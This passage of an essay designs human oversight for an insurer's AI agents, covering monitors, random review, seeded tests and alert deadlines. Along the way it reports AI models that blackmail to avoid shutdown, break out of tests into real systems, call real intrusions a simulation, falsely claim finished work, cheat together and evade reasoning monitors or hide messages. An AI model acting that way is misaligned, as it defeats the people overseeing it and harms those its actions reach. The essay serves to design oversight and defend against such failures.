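This advantage may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent. Models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some kinds of training give them more control over what they write. OpenAI had earlier found that its models struggled to control their reasoning. But according to its system card, GPT-6 Astra controls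 its reasoning better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating. Astra could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of Astra hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

A company may also use a model for months before anyone measures how much control it has over its reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, but the test that showed it didn't exist when Google released the model.

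The best way to compensate is to put more weight on what agents do. Forkast reports that Astra is easier than Sol to monitor from its actions alone, even though its reasoning has become less informative. The insurer could have its monitor score each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and raise an alert if either score is high. This might have caught the Claude model that broke into real systems while describing them as a simulation. Two scores would produce more false alarms than one. If each had a false alarm rate of 0.4%, together they could raise up to 400 false alerts a day, nearly twice what six people can read, so the insurer would need a higher threshold for each.

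### What deters a broker

At a brokerage firm, random review finds some misconduct and may also deter brokers from trying it. A broker who weighs the risk will avoid misconduct if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain.

Suppose a broker could make $20,000 by forging a transfer and would lose $2 million in fines and future earnings if caught. The firm reads 2% of transfer files at random, and its reviewers recognise three in four forgeries, so the chance of detection is 1.5%. The expected penalty is therefore $30,000, which is more than the broker would gain. Because the broker can't know which files will be read, the checks also deter forgery in the 98% that aren't. If the firm read only 0.43% of files, as the insurer does, the expected penalty would fall to about $6,500 and a calculating broker would forge the transfer.

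Real brokers don't always weigh the risk of being caught so carefully. Paul Mozer submitted another false bid the day after confessing to his boss. Still, most brokers have a career to lose, and an agent has nothing comparable. If 100 of the insurer's agents each made one bad payment, reviewers with a 1.5% chance of catching each payment would find one or two. The other 98 or so would go through, and the prospect of review would not have deterred any of the agents.

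In some experiments, models have acted as if they had something to lose. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes earlier test scenarios in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were artificial, but they are a reason not to threaten agents with shutdown. If an agent responded to the threat, it might do so by hiding its mistakes.

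Training may be able to remove a temptation from an AI model, which punishment can't do, and a brokerage firm has no similar way to remove one from its whole staff. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, the company built a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

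OpenAI doesn't explain what caused the improvement. Google's run is an example of how training against a visible fault can hide it. A developer can reduce this risk by scoring only the model's actions, not its reasoning. It should also keep some monitors and seeded tests out of training, because a model trained against a test may have learned only to pass that test.

The insurer can't retrain its agents, but it can change their instructions, take away a tool or report the fault to the developer. Without deterrence, random review depends heavily on this follow-up. If a reviewer finds a bad payment and only reverses it, the agent will probably make the same mistake next time. Losing deterrence matters less for alerts, because the monitor checks every transcript. Deterrence still works on people. Employees have a reason to write better instructions for their agents if they know that someone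 may review those instructions and that careless ones will count against them.

### One fault in thousands of copies

Brokers at the same firm are different people, so one broker's fraud is weak evidence about the others. Agents that run on the same model with the same instructions are much more alike, and they can all fail in the same way at the same time.

A simple random sample works however alike the transcripts are. If the insurer draws 216 transcripts at random from a day's 50,000, it can estimate that day's bad rate in the usual way. Similarity becomes a problem when reviewers read transcripts in batches that share the same instructions. Batching saves time because once a reviewer understands what the instructions require, the second transcript goes faster than the first. But if the first was fine, the second probably is too, so the reviewer learns less from it.

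The effective sample size is the number of unrelated readings that would provide the same amount of information:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of transcripts read, *m* is the number read from each group, and *r* is the correlation within a group. If *r* is 0, two transcripts from the same group are no more alike than any other two. If *r* is 1, a group's transcripts are either all good or all bad.

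Suppose the insurer has 250 sets of instructions, each shared by 20 agents. The reviewers pick 12 sets at random and read 18 transcripts from each, 216 in all. With a correlation of 0.1, the bottom of the fraction is 1 + 17 × 0.1 = 2.7, so the 216 readings provide only as much information as 80 independent ones. The last column assumes that every transcript was clean and the reviewers missed nothing.

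| Correlation within a group | Effective sample size | 95% upper limit on the bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 216 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 80 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 12% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

Reviewers can avoid this loss of information by reading only one transcript from each set of instructions, which makes *m* equal to 1. Even if the constant switching slowed them from 10 minutes a transcript to 12, the 180 transcripts they could read in a day would provide more than twice as much information as 216 read in batches with a correlation of 0.1.

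All 5,000 of the insurer's agents may run on one model, and when the supplier replaces it, they all change at once. Readings taken before the update, however widely spread, can't show how the agents will behave after it. After an update, the insurer should restart its count and read more than usual for the first few days.

Shared faults can also make alerts less reliable. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agents, the mistaken argument that misled them may mislead it too. A monitor that uses another developer's model is less likely to fail this way, though models trained on similar text may make some of the same mistakes. When the monitor detects a shared fault, it may raise hundreds of alerts in an hour, much as one power cut caused a surge of queries from Waymo's cars. Reviewers then need to escalate those alerts as a single case.

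The similarity also makes a fault easier to fix once someone finds it. When Raymond James got rid of a dishonest broker, its other 6,000 or so brokers did not become more honest. But if 500 of the insurer's agents each make the same mistake once a day because of one bad instruction, a reviewer who finds a single example can prevent 500 mistakes a day by correcting that instruction. Reading a transcript is therefore much more valuable than it would be at a brokerage, as long as reviewers check which other agents could have produced each bad transcript. A bad correction spreads just as fast, so the insurer should try each correction on a few agents first.

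### When the damage is faster than the review

Salomon's executives had four weeks to act between Mozer's false bids in April and May. People supervising AI agents have much less time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries and cited by Reid and colleagues, found that agent failures pose particular risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene.

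An alert can prevent harm only if the whole review takes less time than the harm does. At the insurer, a review might take 18 minutes on an ordinary day: one for the monitor to score the action, six waiting for a reviewer, ten for the reviewer to read the transcript, and one to pause the agent. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, an agent may have taken as little as seven minutes to go from finding a real company to downloading its data, and a payment takes seconds.

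So the insurer should sort actions by how long they stay reversible.

| Action | When it becomes hard to undo | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a file whose earlier versions are saved | When the saved versions expire | An alert or random review afterwards |
| Emailing a customer | Immediately | A 30-minute delay before sending |
| Paying a large sum into a new account | Within seconds, for an instant payment | A person's approval beforehand |
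| Deleting records that have no backup | Immediately | A person's approval, or no permission to delete |
| Publishing a password or customer data | Immediately | An automatic block |

Delaying emails by half an hour causes little disruption, because the agent moves on to its next task in the meantime. The email then goes out without anyone's approval unless the monitor has flagged it. Flagged emails wait until someone reads them, so a long queue makes a few customers wait but lets no flagged email out unread. Backups also give a slow reviewer time to act, because they make deletions reversible.

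Requiring approval for every irreversible action would bring back approval fatigue, so the size of the harm matters as well. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is wrong and the insurer never gets the money back. The expected loss is then half a cent on a $50 refund and $20 on a $200,000 settlement. If two minutes of a reviewer's time costs $2, checking the settlement is worthwhile even if the reviewer catches only a quarter of the errors, but checking the refund would cost more than it could save.

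AI agents' speed weakens alerts and escalation most, because these are supposed to interrupt a task in progress. It weakens random review only slightly, because random review is mainly meant to find faults that would otherwise affect later tasks.

### Harm that no single transcript shows

Suppose a fraudster emails the insurer, pretending to be a customer, and asks it to change the customer's bank details. One agent updates the file. The next day a second agent approves a valid claim from the real customer, and a third pays the money into the account on file, which is now the fraudster's. The first agent handled what looked like a routine request and the other two did nothing wrong, so only someone who reads the three transcripts together can see the theft.

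Reid and colleagues explain that failures can emerge from the interaction between agents even if each agent works as intended. They also describe worse possibilities, such as agents that evade monitoring by coordinating through messages with hidden meanings, or whose messages to each other gradually become unreadable to people. They use "collude" to mean a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without assuming human-like intent. Two brokers have to agree to prearrange a trade, and a reviewer may find the email in which they did so, but agents can produce the same result without any agreement, so there may be no such message to find.

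Agents can also cheat as a group. *Google descubre que su IA hace trampa al intentar resolver problemas matemáticos* (Miranda, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents working on maths problems learned to cheat among themselves. If one agent picks up a trick from another, a reviewer who reads only the first agent's transcript may correct that agent but not the one it learned from.

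Reviewing single transcripts at random will almost never reveal harm of this kind. The insurer's reviewers read 0.43% of transcripts, so their chance of reading all three from the stolen claim is about one in 12 million. They would do far better to pick claims at random and read everything connected with each one. If every claim involves three transcripts, the insurer handles about 16,700 claims a day and the reviewers can read 72 of them in full. With no extra reading, their chance of seeing the whole theft rises to one in 231.

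A monitor that scores one transcript at a time has the same weakness, because it may give all three a low score. It needs rules that connect them, such as one that flags any payment to an account whose details changed in the past week. If 1% of claims met that condition, the rule would raise 167 alerts a day, most of what the team can read. An automatic message to the customer's old phone number, asking them to confirm the new account, would resolve nearly all of these alerts without a reviewer. Payment limits should apply to the total that all agents send to an account. Otherwise, five agents could each pay $9,000 into the same account without triggering a $10,000 limit. SpeedRoute had the same weakness because it resolved alerts one at a time.

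Escalation is harder because three teams may run the three agents, and each team can truthfully report that its own agent followed instructions. The insurer should therefore assign each suspicious claim, and not just each alert, to one person with the power to pause any agent that has worked on it.

A company has that power only over its own agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents that one organisation controls, agents from several organisations that follow agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. If a garage's agent negotiates a repair bill with the insurer's agent, the insurer has only its own agent's transcript and can pause only that agent. It could require the garage to share the other transcript as a condition of doing business. It has no such leverage over an unknown agent on the internet, so it would be safer to let its own agents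 collect information there but not commit the company to anything.

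## A worked plan for 5,000 agents and six reviewers

The insurer's six reviewers can read 216 of the day's 50,000 transcripts, so the insurer has to decide how to use those readings. The plan below illustrates one way to do this and is not an established standard. FINRA sets no percentage for random review. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, tells companies to match each alert's response to its risk but gives no deadlines in minutes. Some of the plan's numbers come from research, and several are guesses.

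As before, each agent finishes ten tasks a day and a transcript takes ten minutes to read. The plan also assumes that five of the day's transcripts are seriously bad.

### Dividing the 216 readings

| Use | Readings a day | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 120 | Find bad transcripts |
| Random transcripts | 60 | Reveal problems the monitor doesn't recognise |
| Second readings | 24 | Recheck alerts that a reviewer closed |
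| Seeded tests | 12 | Measure the reviewers' catch rate |

Alerts get the largest share because they include most of the bad transcripts. If the monitor flags 4.5 of the five bad transcripts on an average day, about one alert in 27 is a bad transcript, compared with one transcript in 10,000 overall.

To raise only 120 alerts, the monitor can flag no more than 0.24% of transcripts. The monitor in the earlier threshold example had to flag 1% to catch 90% of the bad transcripts, so this plan needs a better monitor. Alert and block rates vary widely in practice. OpenAI's internal monitor raised moderate alerts on fewer than one transcript in 10,000, while Anthropic reports that the auto-mode classifier blocks something in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto. The same rate at the insurer would mean blocks in 5,000 transcripts a day, so most blocks should make the agent try another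 way without alerting a reviewer.

The 60 random readings will usually find nothing. At a rate of one bad transcript in 10,000, they would include one about every 167 working days. They are there to catch problems such as an update that makes 1% of all transcripts bad without raising any alerts. If reviewers recognise half of the bad transcripts they read, 60 random readings a day would give them a 78% chance of noticing such a problem within a week. The chance would be 53% with 30 readings a day and 95% with 120, but with 120 the insurer could read only half of its alerts.

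Second readings go to alerts that the first reviewer closed as harmless. FINRA suggests something similar for brokerage firms, such as re-reviewing emails from a branch with known problems. If reviewers recognise half of the bad transcripts they see, 24 second readings a day would recover about one missed bad transcript a week. Reading 24 extra alerts a day instead, with the monitor from the threshold example, would find about one every two weeks.

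That comparison assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. Becker and colleagues note that experiments on whether a second searcher helps find rare targets have had mixed results. The second reviewer at least shouldn't know that a colleague has already closed the alert.

### What the reviewers would find

If 4.5 bad transcripts a day reach the reviewers as alerts, the result depends on how many they recognise.

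| Reviewers' catch rate | Bad transcripts found a day, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 14% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 4.1 |

The first rate comes from Anthropic's paid testers, who had to spot a dangerous command among routine permission prompts. The second is between the 39% of hidden defects that programmers fixed in *Looks Fine to Me* and the 70% of planted cancers that radiologists found in normal work. The third is the rate we hope for. None of the people studied was reading alerts about agents, so the insurer's own rate could be anywhere in this range.

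In this plan, better reviewers would help more than a better monitor. If reviewers recognise half of the bad transcripts they see, a monitor that caught every bad transcript would raise the number found from 2.3 a day to 2.5. Keeping the same monitor but raising the reviewers' catch rate to 90% would increase the number to 4.1.

Reviewers read 1,200 randomly chosen transcripts in a month of 20 working days. If they find no bad ones, the bad rate could still be as high as 0.25%, or 125 transcripts a day. If they recognise only half of the bad ones, it could be 250 a day, so the insurer can't confirm its guess of five a day. But if 125 transcripts a day were bad and the monitor caught 90% of them, nearly every alert would be real and the reviewers would soon notice. Any large number of bad transcripts remaining after a clean month would therefore mainly involve problems that the monitor can't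 detect.

### Testing reviewers as airports test screeners

The best evidence on seeded tests comes from airports, which add false images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find out how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill rather than chance. On average, a reliability of 0.7 took 125 tests per screener, 0.8 took 214, and 0.9 took 481.

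A standard formula, which fitted the airport's data well, predicts the reliability of a longer or shorter series of tests:

new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the known reliability and *k* is the new number of tests divided by the old one. The insurer's plan gives each reviewer two tests a day, or 40 a month, so *k* is 40/125 = 0.32. The predicted reliability is 0.43, so more than half of the variation between reviewers' monthly scores would be luck. The insurer's reviewers may differ in skill more than airport screeners do, which would make their scores more reliable, but nobody has checked.

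Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. A reviewer would need 107 working days to reach 214 tests, so the insurer shouldn't reward or discipline anyone for one month's results.

A single reviewer's catch rate is also uncertain. After ten working days, a reviewer has had 20 tests. If they caught 18, the 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The whole team takes 240 tests a month, which gives a more precise estimate of the team's rate. If the team catches 180, the interval is about 69% to 80%. But if those tests cover six kinds of problem equally, there are only 40 of each, and catching 30 of 40 gives an interval of 59% to 87%.

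Scores on planted items can also overstate how well reviewers catch real problems. The airport sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners found 79% of them, a lower rate than for the false images. Screeners who did better on the false images also found more of the real items, so the tests were still a good way to compare people or track a team over time.

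The insurer could run a similar covert check once a week. An employee would have a real agent try something forbidden, such as paying a dummy account, and not tell the reviewers. Unlike a transcript slipped into the queue, this would also test whether the monitor raises the alert and whether the pause works.

Planted transcripts have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 false images. About 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The problem was much worse when the software put the weapon among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%). A fake transcript could have similar flaws, such as a customer number that doesn't exist. The safest method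 is to copy a real transcript and change as little as possible. The copy must not be linked to a working agent, or a reviewer who passes the test will pause real work.

The tests also need to stay difficult. At the airport, the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over the four years, probably because most screeners were scoring close to the maximum. They may have improved, or just learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

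A planted transcript is also a poor test of reviewers if two experienced people can't agree that it is bad. AI personas disagreed widely about Turan's 125 agent actions, with the most pragmatic calling 87 safe and the cautious one only 45.

The insurer could put eight of each day's tests among the alerts and four among the random readings. This would raise the share of bad items in the alert queue from about 4% to 10%, which should make reviewers more attentive. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a simulation of video surveillance in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, but 25% when threats were more frequent.

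The tests should cover every kind of serious problem, but not necessarily in equal numbers. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, even a kind of target that made up a fifth of the tests became somewhat easier to find, although in one experiment this happened only if people learned afterwards what they had missed.

### Alert levels and deadlines

IMDA suggests that reviewers look at low-priority alerts at a scheduled time and that a high-priority alert halt the agent until someone has assessed it. The insurer could use four priority levels.

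| Level | Example | What software does at once | What a person does | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Payment to an account nobody approved | Blocks the action and pauses the agent | Opens it within 5 minutes, decides within 20 | 10 |
| High | Email containing another customer's data | Holds the email; the agent does other work | Opens it within 15 minutes, decides within 30 | 30 |
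| Medium | Agent reads a file unrelated to its task | Records it | Decides by the end of the next working day | 80 |
| Low | Agent says unfinished work is done | Returns the task to the agent | Checks the totals weekly | Not read individually |

To set the levels, the insurer could borrow the scale that Anthropic used to grade harm in Claude Code sessions. A score of 0 means a fully reversible change on the user's own machine, 7 means something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 means irreversible harm to the whole company. The insurer could treat anything that would score 7 or more as critical. One of Anthropic's own agents came close to causing harm at that level when it failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

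False claims of success are at the lowest level because they alone could raise about 1,000 alerts a day. Software can catch many of them by rerunning the tests or checking that a promised record exists. A false claim that affects a payment or a customer should go to a higher level.

At the top two levels, a slow reviewer delays the work but doesn't let the action through. The deadlines should still be achievable. If all six reviewers are on duty and the next one to finish a reading takes the most urgent alert, a critical alert would wait just under two minutes on average. About 6% would wait more than five minutes, and those should trigger a call to the senior reviewer. The first deadline covers only opening the alert, because reading it takes another ten minutes.

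The deadlines are harder to meet at night. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each, so a team of six can rarely have two reviewers on duty overnight. IMDA recommends denying an action by default if no supervisor is reachable. The insurer's agents could prepare payments overnight and send them in the morning.

Limits on what an agent can do are useful because they don't depend on anyone reading an alert. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. The insurer could set a daily ceiling for each group of payment agents.

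Similar alerts about agents with the same instructions would go to one reviewer as a single case, except for alerts about large payments. That reviewer could pause the whole group if the agents share the fault.

### What the reviewer sees

IMDA advises showing people short decision requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in ordinary language. In one example, it explains that a long database command will make a compressed backup and won't change the original.

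The insurer's alert page could start with a sentence such as "This agent tried to pay $48,000 to an account added yesterday." The page would then show the original instruction, the exact action, the matching bank record and any earlier alerts about agents with the same instructions. The agent's explanation should come last, because it may be persuasive but wrong. An AI model could write the opening sentence, but the reviewer must be able to check it against the action.

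IMDA also suggests showing a confidence score, which could help reviewers concentrate or lead them to dismiss any alert with a low score. The insurer could find out which by showing the score in half of its seeded tests. With 120 tests in each half, a month's results would reveal only a large difference, roughly 11 percentage points or more.

Reviewers should have to write a reason before closing a critical alert, as IMDA suggests for high-risk approvals. A compulsory waiting time would probably help less. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people wait before answering didn't stop them from missing rare targets.

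IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean they approve everything. At the insurer, where only about one alert in 27 is real, the seeded tests are a better check.

### When to cut the number of agents

The number of agents that the reviewers can support depends on how often the monitor raises an alert:

maximum agents = alert readings a day / (tasks per agent a day × share of transcripts flagged)

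For the insurer, the maximum is 120 / (10 × 0.0024) = 5,000 agents, so the plan has no room for growth. If an update raised the share of flagged transcripts to 0.36%, the 5,000 agents would generate 180 alerts a day and the maximum would drop to 3,333 agents.

If 60 or more alerts are unread at the end of a day, the reviewers could skip the next day's second readings and read 24 more alerts instead. If 60 or more are unread two days in a row, the insurer would cut the number of agents to the formula's maximum, starting with those whose work can wait. In the example, 60 alerts would be unread after the first day and 96 after the second. With 3,333 agents and 24 extra alerts read each day, the team would clear the backlog in four days.

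The reviewers shouldn't take time from the random readings or the seeded tests during a busy week, because that is when they are most likely to start missing things. The cut should also happen automatically unless a named executive signs a written exception. Otherwise the managers who depend on the agents' work will always have a reason to delay it.

### Where the plan breaks

The table below changes one assumption at a time. It assumes that reviewers recognise half of the bad transcripts they read, and that they choose alerts at random when there are too many to read. The last column is the number of people needed to read every alert, reread a fifth of the alerts, and still do the 60 random readings and 12 tests a day.

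| Change | Alerts a day | Bad transcripts found a day | Bad transcripts a day that a clean month can't rule out | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 2.3 of 5 | 125 | 6 |
| 50,000 agents | 1,200 | 2.3 of 50 | 1,250 | 42 |
| One-hour transcripts | 120 | 0.4 of 5 | 750 | 36 |
| False alarm rate of 1% | 504 | 0.5 of 5 | 125 | 19 |

With 50,000 agents, the six reviewers would be just as busy and find just as many bad transcripts, but they would miss more than 95% of the total instead of 55%. Anyone who looked only at their output wouldn't notice the difference. The insurer would need either more reviewers or a monitor that flagged only 0.024% of transcripts and still caught nearly all of the bad ones. Ten times as many agents would require only seven times as many reviewers, because the random sample doesn't have to grow.

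The plan would suffer most if each transcript took an hour to read. The team could then read only 36 a day: 20 alerts, ten random transcripts, four second readings and two tests. Each reviewer would take a test every three days, so it would take a year and a half for each to complete 125. Agents would probably finish fewer tasks if the tasks were longer, which would help. Reviewers could also read only the ten minutes of a transcript that the monitor flags as suspicious, but they might then miss harm that builds up gradually.

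Even a 1% false alarm rate is lower than many monitors achieve on difficult tests. If the reviewers did nothing but read alerts, they could read 216 a day and would find only about one bad transcript among them. They would find more by reading the highest-scoring alerts first, as long as higher scores mean a transcript is more likely to be bad. Without a better monitor or more staff, the insurer would have to cut the number of agents from 5,000 to about 1,190.

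The plan can also fail even if the workload stays the same. If the reviewers' catch rate turns out to be 14%, they will miss more than four of the five bad transcripts each day, however well the queue runs. The insurer should then rely much more on automatic blocks and take dangerous tools away from its agents.

### Starting with 500 agents

Most of the plan's inputs are guesses that the insurer could replace with its own measurements.

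| Number | Basis |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes a transcript, six reading hours a day | Guess |
| Five bad transcripts a day | Guess |
| Monitor flags 0.24% of transcripts and catches 90% of the bad ones | Guess; real alert rates vary widely |
| Reviewers' catch rate | Experiments on other tasks |
| Number of tests needed to compare reviewers | Research on airport screeners |
| Limit on the bad rate after a clean month | Arithmetic, if reviewers miss nothing |
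| Division of readings, alert levels and deadlines | Judgement |

Six hours of reading a day may be too much. The EU lets baggage screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time. However, the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time.

The insurer could start small and measure these things before it depends on them. According to IMDA, Singapore's Government Technology Agency started small with coding agents. At first it gave them only to its own staff, for low-risk systems, without connections to outside tools. It built better logging and controls before it began to offer the agents to other agencies.

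With 500 agents, the insurer would have 5,000 transcripts a day and, if the guessed alert rate of 0.24% is right, 12 alerts. The six reviewers could keep their 36 tests and second readings and still read 168 random transcripts a day. If they found no bad transcripts in a month, and had not missed any in their sample, they could rule out a bad rate above 0.09%, or between four and five transcripts a day. They would also learn how long a reading takes and how many alerts the monitor actually raises.

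The insurer could then double the number of agents each month, reaching 5,000 after four months, as long as it still expects no more than 120 alerts a day. It should also require good evidence that the reviewers catch more than half of the seeded tests. For the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 50%, they would have to catch about 137 of the month's 240. When the supplier releases a new model, the insurer should again try it on 500 agents first, because the alert rate and the kinds of mistake reviewers must recognise may change.
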